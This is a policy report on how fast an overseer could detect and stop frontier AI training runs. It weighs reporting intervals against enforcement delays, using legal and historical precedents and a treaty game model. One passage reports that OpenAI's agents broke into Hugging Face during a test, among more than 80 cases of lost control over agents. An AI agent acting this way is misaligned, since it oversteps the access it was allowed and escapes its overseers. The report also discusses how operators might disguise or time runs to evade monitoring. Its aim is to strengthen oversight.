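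The overseer would also need to check that companies observed the waiting period. An auditor could search Dean and Larsen's job logs for research that involved a model still in its waiting period. Safety tests would be harder to check, because the auditor would have to decide whether a test was also helping to improve the next model.

Those logs also arrive with a delay. If companies send them every two weeks and processing takes a day, an auditor might not learn until day 15 that a company had used a model on the first day of a 14-day wait. The auditor could then only prove a past violation, because the wait would be over. With daily batches, the auditor would know by day 2. A short wait therefore requires faster reporting of how companies use their models, even though it leaves more time to report the training itself.

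## How long enforcement takes

The examples so far allow 20 days from an alert to an action that halts a run or blocks a release. In real cases, enforcement has taken from 90 minutes to more than four years, depending largely on whether someone already had the power to act when the evidence arrived. None of the cases below halted a frontier training run. A few concern AI models, and the rest are analogies from cloud computing, aviation, trade controls and nuclear inspections.

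### Stops within hours or days

A company that rents out chips can stop a customer's training by suspending the account. Amazon did this to the social network Parler after the riot at the US Capitol. It gave notice on 9 January 2021 and cut off Parler's hosting late the next day, after several weeks of complaining about violent posts. Microsoft announced on 25 September 2025 that it had disabled some of an Israeli military unit's services, 50 days after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Neither case involved training, but in both, switching off the service was easy and most of the delay came from deciding whether to do it.

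Suspension works only on operators that rent their chips. If a company trains in its own data centre, the overseer needs control over the company or its electricity supply.

The US government forced a frontier model offline in June 2026, three days after its release. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone late that day (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against a known way around the model's safeguards.

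That order ended access to finished models, and it is unclear whether the same power could halt training. The government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Perez notes that Congress has created no general power to stop an AI system, and that state laws instead require reports and assessments. Officials can also ask a company to delay a model voluntarily. OpenAI protested such a request that June but complied, and released GPT-5.6 in July.

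Aviation regulators have had clear emergency powers for decades. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second crash of that model in five months. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US regulator on 13 March, all before anyone had established the cause. The American order took effect at once, except that aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. But the first crash, in Indonesia, happened 135 days before the American order, and the same regulators let the aircraft keep flying after it. An authority that can act within a day may still wait for a second accident before it feels sure enough to act.

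### Emergency court orders

An American court can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two if the applicant has the evidence ready. In April 2011, the US government sued the unknown operators of Coreflood, a network of infected computers. The next day, a judge let it take over the servers that controlled the network. But Coreflood had been running for years, and investigators had needed time to learn which servers to seize. Perez writes that in such cases generally, a fast ruling does not remove the time needed to find the threat and a way to stop it.

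An order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts 14 days at most, and the court can extend it once for the same period. That is long enough to interrupt a nine-day run, but the overseer would have to win a longer injunction before the order expired. The US Supreme Court has held that this requires showing that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Raw alerts may not meet this standard, because slightly more than half of the alarms were false in the earlier example of daily power tests on 1,000 clusters. A judge would probably want job logs or a hash of the weights as well.

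Courts can also leave in place or undo a stop that someone else has ordered. Parler sued Amazon the day after losing its hosting, and ten days later a judge declined to order Amazon to restore it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. A district court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second ban with the same effect. An overseer that halted all large training runs because of one alarming model could expect a similar challenge.

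### Information requests and regulators' orders

The European Commission has the most explicit powers over general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and test the model. It can then ask the developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

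The Act sets no standard timetable for these steps. Each information request has its own deadline, and the Commission must give the developer a chance to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The power to withdraw or recall a model could stop a release in Europe, but the Act does not list halting a training run among the available measures.

A regulator can move quickly through such steps. Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 how its chatbot handled personal data. It found the reply wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The Commission has been much slower under a similar law on online platforms. It opened formal proceedings against the social network X on 18 December 2023 and fined it almost two years later, on 5 December 2025. Both cases concern services already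 in use, and the Italian order rested on privacy law.

California's case against OpenAI, which is closer to AI development, concerns the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. The legal response took months. An early step was a letter from 15 state attorneys general telling OpenAI to preserve materials (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026).

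| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack | 0 |
| 4 August | News of the letter telling OpenAI to preserve its records | 14 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report | 36 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | 71 |
| 16 November | California sues | 118 |

California's lawsuit against OpenAI has not yet forced the company to stop anything. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it had already strengthened its safeguards. The state also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in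 which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, 80 incidents would cost them $400,000 in total, but it could count violations differently.

The complaint covers how OpenAI developed, trained and tested its models, but the central event was a test of existing models. The state did not have to prove that the company had exceeded a computing limit. A training case might take less than 118 days if the usage records were clear, or much longer if the operator disputed what they meant.

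### Penalties after the fact

Trade controls on advanced technology give a better idea of how long it takes to punish a concealed or disputed violation. The table shows three American cases.

| Case | Conduct | Discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate: hard drives sold to Huawei | August 2020 to September 2021 | Public allegations by US Senate staff, October 2021 | $300 million penalty, April 2023 |
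| Cadence: chip-design technology sold to a Chinese military university | February 2015 to April 2021 | First subpoena, February 2021 | Agreement to plead guilty and pay about $140 million, July 2025 |
| Hao Global: Nvidia H100 and H200 chips smuggled abroad | October 2024 to May 2025 | Date not public | Guilty plea, October 2025 |

The Seagate penalty came 18 months after the public allegations, and the Cadence agreement came more than four years after the first subpoena. Hao Global pleaded guilty five months after its last illegal shipment, so cases against small smugglers can move faster. All three cases are analogies for enforcement against a training run. Hao Global's H100s and H200s could have trained AI models, but the offence was exporting them, regardless of how the buyers used them.

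Late penalties can still discourage violations. The US government estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than twice the company's profit from the illegal sales. But many violators are never caught. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, while prosecutions and journalists have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes. Location checks on chips would help mainly by giving investigators leads, which officials would still have to follow up.

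Regulators have also ordered companies to delete models, the penalty that bears most directly on training. The photo company Everalbum trained face-recognition software on its customers' pictures without proper consent between 2017 and 2019. In May 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission gave it 90 days to delete the resulting models. The order relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied. Perez warns that outsiders cannot easily confirm such a deletion, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a model hard to recognise. A developer of a secret frontier model could make many copies of it in 90 days.

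### When the violator is a state

Enforcement against a state, which cannot be subpoenaed like a company, can take years, as Iran's nuclear case shows. On 14 August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. International inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The council imposed its first sanctions on 23 December 2006, four years and four months after the disclosures.

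In 2003, diplomacy led Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and the suspension lasted, with interruptions, until early 2006. The time to the first sanctions therefore overstates how long Iran could work freely. Faster measurements of nuclear material would have done little to shorten the wait for sanctions, because governments already knew about the sites and disagreed over what to do.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets deadlines in hours and days to avoid such delays. A state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft treaty's executive council can also order a challenge inspection, and the accused state must then admit inspectors within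 24 hours. Until they enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states could sabotage, seize or destroy the chips. The draft cites recent precedents, including Israel's air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the American strikes nine days later.

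These deadlines may not help against the United States and China, the states that matter most. Both would be among the council's first members, and its decisions need their agreement. If American officials suspected a Chinese data centre, China could block the inspection. The five days allowed for an explanation are also longer than the 22 hours in which 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. For declared sites, the draft relies on inspectors who are already there. In an emergency, a state could skip the earlier steps and act alone, with the dangers of attacking another power.

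Once a state agrees to cooperate, stopping the chips is simple. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all chips sit in monitored facilities, someone can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Four of the eight treaty proposals they compare include some kind of kill switch. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside the legal and political obstacles to using one.

### How delay weakens an agreement between rivals

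A state that cannot stop its rival may still be able to end its own restraint. This is the response in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan's model of a treaty pause during which a follower may secretly continue. If the leader finds out in time, it restarts its own research. The response window, *w*, is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart:

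*w* = catch-up time − delay in acting

Both states pay for monitoring, which produces evidence of cheating at random moments, *m* times a month on average. The chance that a cheat escapes notice throughout the window is therefore e^(−*mw*). In Gan's example, each state values continued cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A cheat that the leader catches in time ends up in the race. Cheating does not pay if:

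3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

Rearranging this gives:

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*

So the monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to the window. If the window halves, the states need twice as much.

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, but monitoring reduces that benefit by 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Each state will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. With this limit, the formula above gives a minimum window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

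As computing power grows during the pause, the window shrinks. With no delay in acting, the figures are:

| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Within the limit of 0.0556? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | No |

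The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and voluntary cooperation then fails. Cheaper monitoring would postpone this, while a slow response would bring it forward:

| Delay in acting | Last date at the original monitoring cost | Last date at half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 | Month 31.8 |
| One month | Month 14.8 | Month 30.6 |
| Two months | Month 10.9 | Month 25.4 |

A fixed reporting delay would have the same effect as a delay in acting, since both use up time before the leader can restart. At the original cost, the first month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. By that ratio, moving from daily batches to a live feed would extend the agreement by only a few days, but moving from quarterly to monthly reports would extend it by several months.

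These results come from illustrative assumptions and do not estimate how long a real treaty would last. Gan has no evidence for the values the two states place on each outcome. The 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and the model assumes computing power doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, cooperation would fail at month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and the agreement could never begin at the original monitoring cost.

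The model also treats a temporary loss of the lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final stage of AI development first. For governments that care only about who finishes first, the window would matter less than the table suggests.

Monitoring can deter cheating even if it would miss most secret advances until too late. In the example, the monitoring required at the start of the pause makes cheating not worth the risk, but it would catch only 32% of secret advances in time and take 31 months on average to find one. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching its rival within 12 months would need an average of 0.19 findings a month, about 3.5 times what either state would pay for.

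The threat to restart must also be credible. If a race is dangerous enough, the leader may prefer to remain paused even after it catches the follower violating the pause, and the follower may expect this. In one version of Gan's model with high risks, the threat becomes credible only after six months of joint safety research, and cooperation fails about four months later. Better data would not solve this problem, because the leader would already know about the violation.

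### Does slow enforcement make fast data pointless?

If enforcement is slow, faster data may not help an overseer stop a training run. Suppose an overseer needs five days to recognise training, one to process the records and 118 to get a court order, the time California took just to file its lawsuit. A 100-day run would end before the order even if the data arrived instantly. Quarterly reports would have worked just as well, cost less and revealed fewer secrets. Perez considers courts and agencies least equipped for a catastrophe that "unfolds faster than a court or an agency can act".

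Early data also doesn't help if nobody understands it. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure before a toxic leak that killed four workers, but the operators blamed a familiar condensation problem. An overseer that received hundreds of false alarms a month might easily dismiss a real one too.

But slow enforcement can make the reporting schedule more important if the aim is to stop a release, because it leaves fewer days for reporting. Suppose the model is due for release 60 days after the 100-day run ends, so the overseer has 160 days in all. With monthly reports, the worst case is 5 + 30 + 1 + 118 = 154 days, six days before the release. With quarterly reports, it is 214 days, 54 days after the release.

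Detailed records could also shorten enforcement. California served its subpoena 71 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack and sued 47 days after that. An overseer that already held signed job logs would need less time to obtain documents, and the operator would have less time to alter them. The time saved depends more on the quality of the records than on how often they arrive, since even a live power reading would not show investigators what the chips had been doing.

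For short runs, frequent reports and the power to act quickly help little without each other. Take a nine-day run of 10^25 FLOP on 32,000 H100s, again with five days for recognition and one for processing. If the overseer gets daily reports but needs 20 days to act, it may not halt the operator until day 27, long after the run has ended. If it can act within a day but gets monthly reports, it may not halt the operator until day 37. With daily reports and the power to act within a day, it can do so by day 8. An overseer that made only one of these faster might wrongly conclude that speed made no difference.

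Fast reporting alone is unlikely to lead governments to create powers to stop a training run quickly, though its supporters argue that an early warning gives them a reason to do so. Aviation supports this argument up to a point, since a regulator can ground an aircraft in a day under powers lawmakers gave it in advance. But governments were warned about Iran's nuclear program in 2002 and still took years to agree on sanctions. A legislature that set up live monitoring before granting powers to act on it could leave overseers watching runs they had no authority to stop.

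It makes more sense to write the overseer's enforcement powers into law before paying for the fastest data feed. Under American workplace safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the employer and workers and recommend that the Labor Secretary go to court. The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency issue its own emergency order, effective for up to 60 days, when a lawsuit would take too long. An AI overseer that could issue similar orders could pause a run first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

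Perez proposes something similar for AI agents: a duty on operators to keep their systems stoppable, emergency authority over the computing infrastructure, and guaranteed access to evidence for supervisors. Only seven of the 40 AI laws, policies and other governance documents in the survey contain binding requirements on stopping. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of them. For AI agents, the technical means to stop them were usually missing. Training runs should be easier to stop, since the operator can end the job or someone can cut the power. For them, legal authority is more likely to be missing.

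The main danger of letting officials act quickly is that they will act on weak evidence or for political reasons. In June, the government disclosed no specific finding to justify its order, and Anthropic argued that other public models had similar abilities. A pause in training at least does limited damage, because the operator can resume from a saved copy. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping 32,000 chips idle costs about $1.5 million a day. A law could require the government to cover that cost if a court later found the pause unjustified.

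## Each reporting schedule tested on three example runs

The best reporting schedule depends heavily on the training run. A monthly report may arrive a third of the way through one run but a month after another has ended. This section tests each schedule on three hypothetical runs: a long run by a company, a very short run on a huge cluster, and a secret run by a state.

### The three runs

In the **100-day run**, a company finishes training a model on day 100 and plans to release it 60 days later, on day 160. The training length is based on GPT-4 and Grok-3.

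The 60-day gap is an assumption supported only by indirect evidence. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) quizzed models about news events and used the date at which their answers got worse to estimate when pretraining ended. Shankar estimates that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-5.6 in late February 2026, about four months before its July release. Later stages of training must have filled part of that time, so the true gap was shorter. Shankar also suggests that companies may release a model based on unfinished pretraining once it beats their previous one, which would leave no gap.

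In the **3-day run**, a company uses a million H100-equivalents to train a model with 10^26 FLOP and releases it 14 days after training ends. At 40% of peak speed, training takes 2.9 days, so the release falls on about day 17.

Clusters of this size are only now appearing. Epoch AI put the largest data centre in late May 2026 at about 760,000 H100-equivalents and expected another, Colossus 2, to reach 1.1 million in July. It bases most of these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and warns that an operator might not use a whole site as one training cluster. The run could take from one to six days across the range of chip efficiencies given earlier. The 14-day gap is a guess at how quickly a company in a hurry might release a model.

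**The 180-day run.** A state secretly leaves an agreement that limits AI training and trains a model for 180 days, with no plan to release it. It keeps sending usage records because stopping would reveal that it had left. No such run is publicly known. The largest runs would have lasted roughly 180 days by the end of 2026 if the past trend had continued.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. In 180 days at 40% of peak speed, that many chips could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* within nine hours. Other states are therefore unlikely to prevent the violation, though they might stop the run before the model is complete.

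### The delays

All three examples assume that the detector takes one day to recognize a training run. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues caught 87% of the best-disguised runs in that time. The dates below apply only to runs that the detector catches.

Processing takes two days, one more than in earlier examples, to leave time for checking that the records are intact. No published measurement shows how long the checking would take.

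Enforcement takes 1, 30 or 120 days in these tests. One day is about as fast as aviation regulators have grounded an aircraft. The 120-day figure is rounded up from the 118 days between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and the lawsuit that Boone reported. Thirty days is just a round number between the two.

With a reporting interval of *I* days, the overseer's alert comes on these days of the run:

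- worst case = 1 + *I* + 2 = *I* + 3
- average = 1 + *I*/2 + 2 = *I*/2 + 3

The overseer acts 1, 30 or 120 days after the alert. The average is a fair guide for a company that ignores the data delivery dates when it starts training, while the worst case is a fair guide for an operator that is hiding a run.

### The results

In the table, a month is 30 days and a quarter is 90. Averages are in brackets. The last three columns show the worst-case day on which the overseer acts. "Run" means the overseer halts training, "release" means training has ended but it can still block the release, and "late" means it can do neither.

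| Run | Reports | Day of alert | Training complete at alert | 1-day enforcement | 30-day enforcement | 120-day enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-day | Streaming | 3 (3) | 3% (3%) | 4, run | 33, run | 123, release |
| 100-day | Daily | 4 (3.5) | 4% (3.5%) | 5, run | 34, run | 124, release |
| 100-day | Monthly | 33 (18) | 33% (18%) | 34, run | 63, run | 153, release |
| 100-day | Quarterly | 93 (48) | 93% (48%) | 94, run | 123, release | 213, late |
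| 100-day | Yearly | 368 (185.5) | 100% (100%) | 369, late | 398, late | 488, late |
| 3-day | Streaming | 3 (3) | 100% (100%) | 4, release | 33, late | 123, late |
| 3-day | Daily | 4 (3.5) | 100% (100%) | 5, release | 34, late | 124, late |
| 3-day | Monthly | 33 (18) | 100% (100%) | 34, late | 63, late | 153, late |
| 3-day | Quarterly | 93 (48) | 100% (100%) | 94, late | 123, late | 213, late |
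| 3-day | Yearly | 368 (185.5) | 100% (100%) | 369, late | 398, late | 488, late |
| 180-day | Streaming | 3 (3) | 2% (2%) | 4, run | 33, run | 123, run |
| 180-day | Daily | 4 (3.5) | 2% (2%) | 5, run | 34, run | 124, run |
| 180-day | Monthly | 33 (18) | 18% (10%) | 34, run | 63, run | 153, run |
| 180-day | Quarterly | 93 (48) | 52% (27%) | 94, run | 123, run | 213, late |
| 180-day | Yearly | 368 (185.5) | 100% (100%) | 369, late | 398, late | 488, late |

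In the 100-day run with monthly reports, the evidence is complete at the end of day 1. In the worst case, the operator has delivered its monthly records just before then, so the next batch arrives on day 31. Processing takes until day 33, when a third of the training is done. An overseer that needs 30 days to act halts the run on day 63. If it needs 120 days, it acts on day 153, which is 53 days after training ended but a week before the release.

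For the 3-day run with daily reports, the evidence is again complete at the end of day 1. The records arrive on day 2 and are ready on day 4, about a day after training ended. If the overseer can act within a day, it acts on day 5 and blocks the release, which would have come 12 days later. If enforcement takes 30 days, it acts on day 34, 17 days after the release.

Several schedules that fail in the worst case would still work for some start dates. With quarterly reports and 30-day enforcement, the overseer would halt the 100-day run in time for about 74% of random start dates. With yearly reports, it would stop the 180-day run in time for about 48% of start dates if it could act within a day. A company that started training without regard to the reporting schedule would therefore run a real risk of interruption, but a state that can choose its start date could avoid that risk by timing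 the run around the reports.

A "Run" entry in the table can also be a poor result, such as a halt on day 94 of 100. According to Shavit, research on scaling suggests that a model's loss falls at best logarithmically as compute increases, so the last few days of training add little.

### Which delay matters most

The delays add up, so cutting a day from any of them lets the overseer act a day sooner. But some delays can be shortened far more than others. Moving from monthly to daily reports saves at most 29 days, and 14.5 on average, while shortening enforcement from 120 days to 30 saves 90 days every time.

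For the 100-day run with monthly reports and 120-day enforcement, switching to daily reports would move the overseer's action from day 153 to day 124, still too late to stop the training. Faster enforcement alone would move it to day 63. An overseer that can make only one of these improvements should choose faster enforcement.

The order can change once enforcement takes 30 days. If the same overseer receives quarterly reports, it acts on day 123. Monthly reports would let it act on day 63, while cutting enforcement to one day would only let it act on day 94. With yearly reports, the interval between reports is by far the largest delay, and moving to quarterly reports would save up to 275 days, more than any improvement in enforcement considered here.

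Recognition and processing together take three days, which makes little difference to the long runs but determines whether the overseer can stop the 3-day run at all. With streaming and one-day enforcement, the overseer would act about 27 hours too late. It could stop the run if processing took less than about 21 hours instead of two days. If the run was obvious enough to recognise in ten minutes, processing took an hour, and officials gave the operator only 90 minutes to comply, as the US government gave Anthropic in June, training would stop after less than three hours, when it was 4% complete.

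The table is slightly too pessimistic about the 3-day run, because it combines the recognition time for a well-disguised run with the length of an undisguised one. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest disguise raised the computing needed by 93%, or by 81% when they tuned the training separately for each method. If that held at full scale, the disguised run would last 5.2 to 5.6 days, and streaming with one-day enforcement would stop it on day 4 if the detector caught it. The detector would probably recognise an undisguised run within minutes, but the overseer would still act about three hours too late because of the two days of processing.

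Operators can also change the result by using more chips. If the company in the first example used twice as many at the same efficiency, the run would take 50 days. Monthly reports with 30-day enforcement would then be too late to stop it. The overseer would lose 50 days, more than it could gain by moving from monthly reports to streaming.

The release gap matters most when enforcement is slow. If the company released the model 14 days after the 100-day run ended instead of 60, the overseer would have until day 114 to act. If enforcement took 120 days, even streaming would be too late, because the overseer would not act until day 123.

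The enforcement times are probably the least realistic inputs for the state's run. Even 120 days is optimistic, given that the first UN sanctions on Iran took more than four years. If a rival government needed that long to stop the run, no reporting schedule would help it do so before training finished. It could still restart its own research, which requires only the alert. Quarterly reports would provide that alert by day 93, while the state was still training. With yearly reports, the alert might come on day 368, more than six months after the state had finished.

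### The longest interval that works

The longest interval that still meets a deadline is:

longest interval = deadline − 3 days − enforcement time

The table also includes the midpoint of the two longer runs, for an overseer that doesn't want to leave the operator with a nearly finished model. At exactly the interval shown, the overseer would act right at the deadline, so a real schedule should be a little shorter. "None" means that even streaming would be too slow.

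| Aim | 1-day enforcement | 30-day enforcement | 120-day enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the 100-day run by its midpoint | 46 days | 17 days | None |
| Halt the 100-day run before it ends | 96 days | 67 days | None |
| Block the release after the 100-day run | 156 days | 127 days | 37 days |
| Halt the 3-day run before it ends | None | None | None |
| Block the release after the 3-day run | 13 days | None | None |
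| Halt the 180-day run by its midpoint | 86 days | 57 days | None |
| Halt the 180-day run before it ends | 176 days | 147 days | 57 days |

If an overseer can act within 30 days, fortnightly reports would be enough to halt either of the two longer runs by its midpoint, so a live feed would add little. If enforcement takes 120 days, monthly reports achieve as much as any other schedule could.

The overseer needs much faster data for the 3-day run, but the added speed helps only if the overseer can act quickly. With weekly reports and one-day enforcement, the overseer would block the release by day 11. Halting the training itself would require shortening the fixed delays as well as streaming the data.

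Larger clusters will make even that harder. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but projects that one in Cedar Rapids will reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. If an operator could use the whole site efficiently, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 20 hours and end before a one-day test was complete. To prevent such a run, an overseer would need the power to approve it in advance, or chips that stop unless they receive permission to continue.
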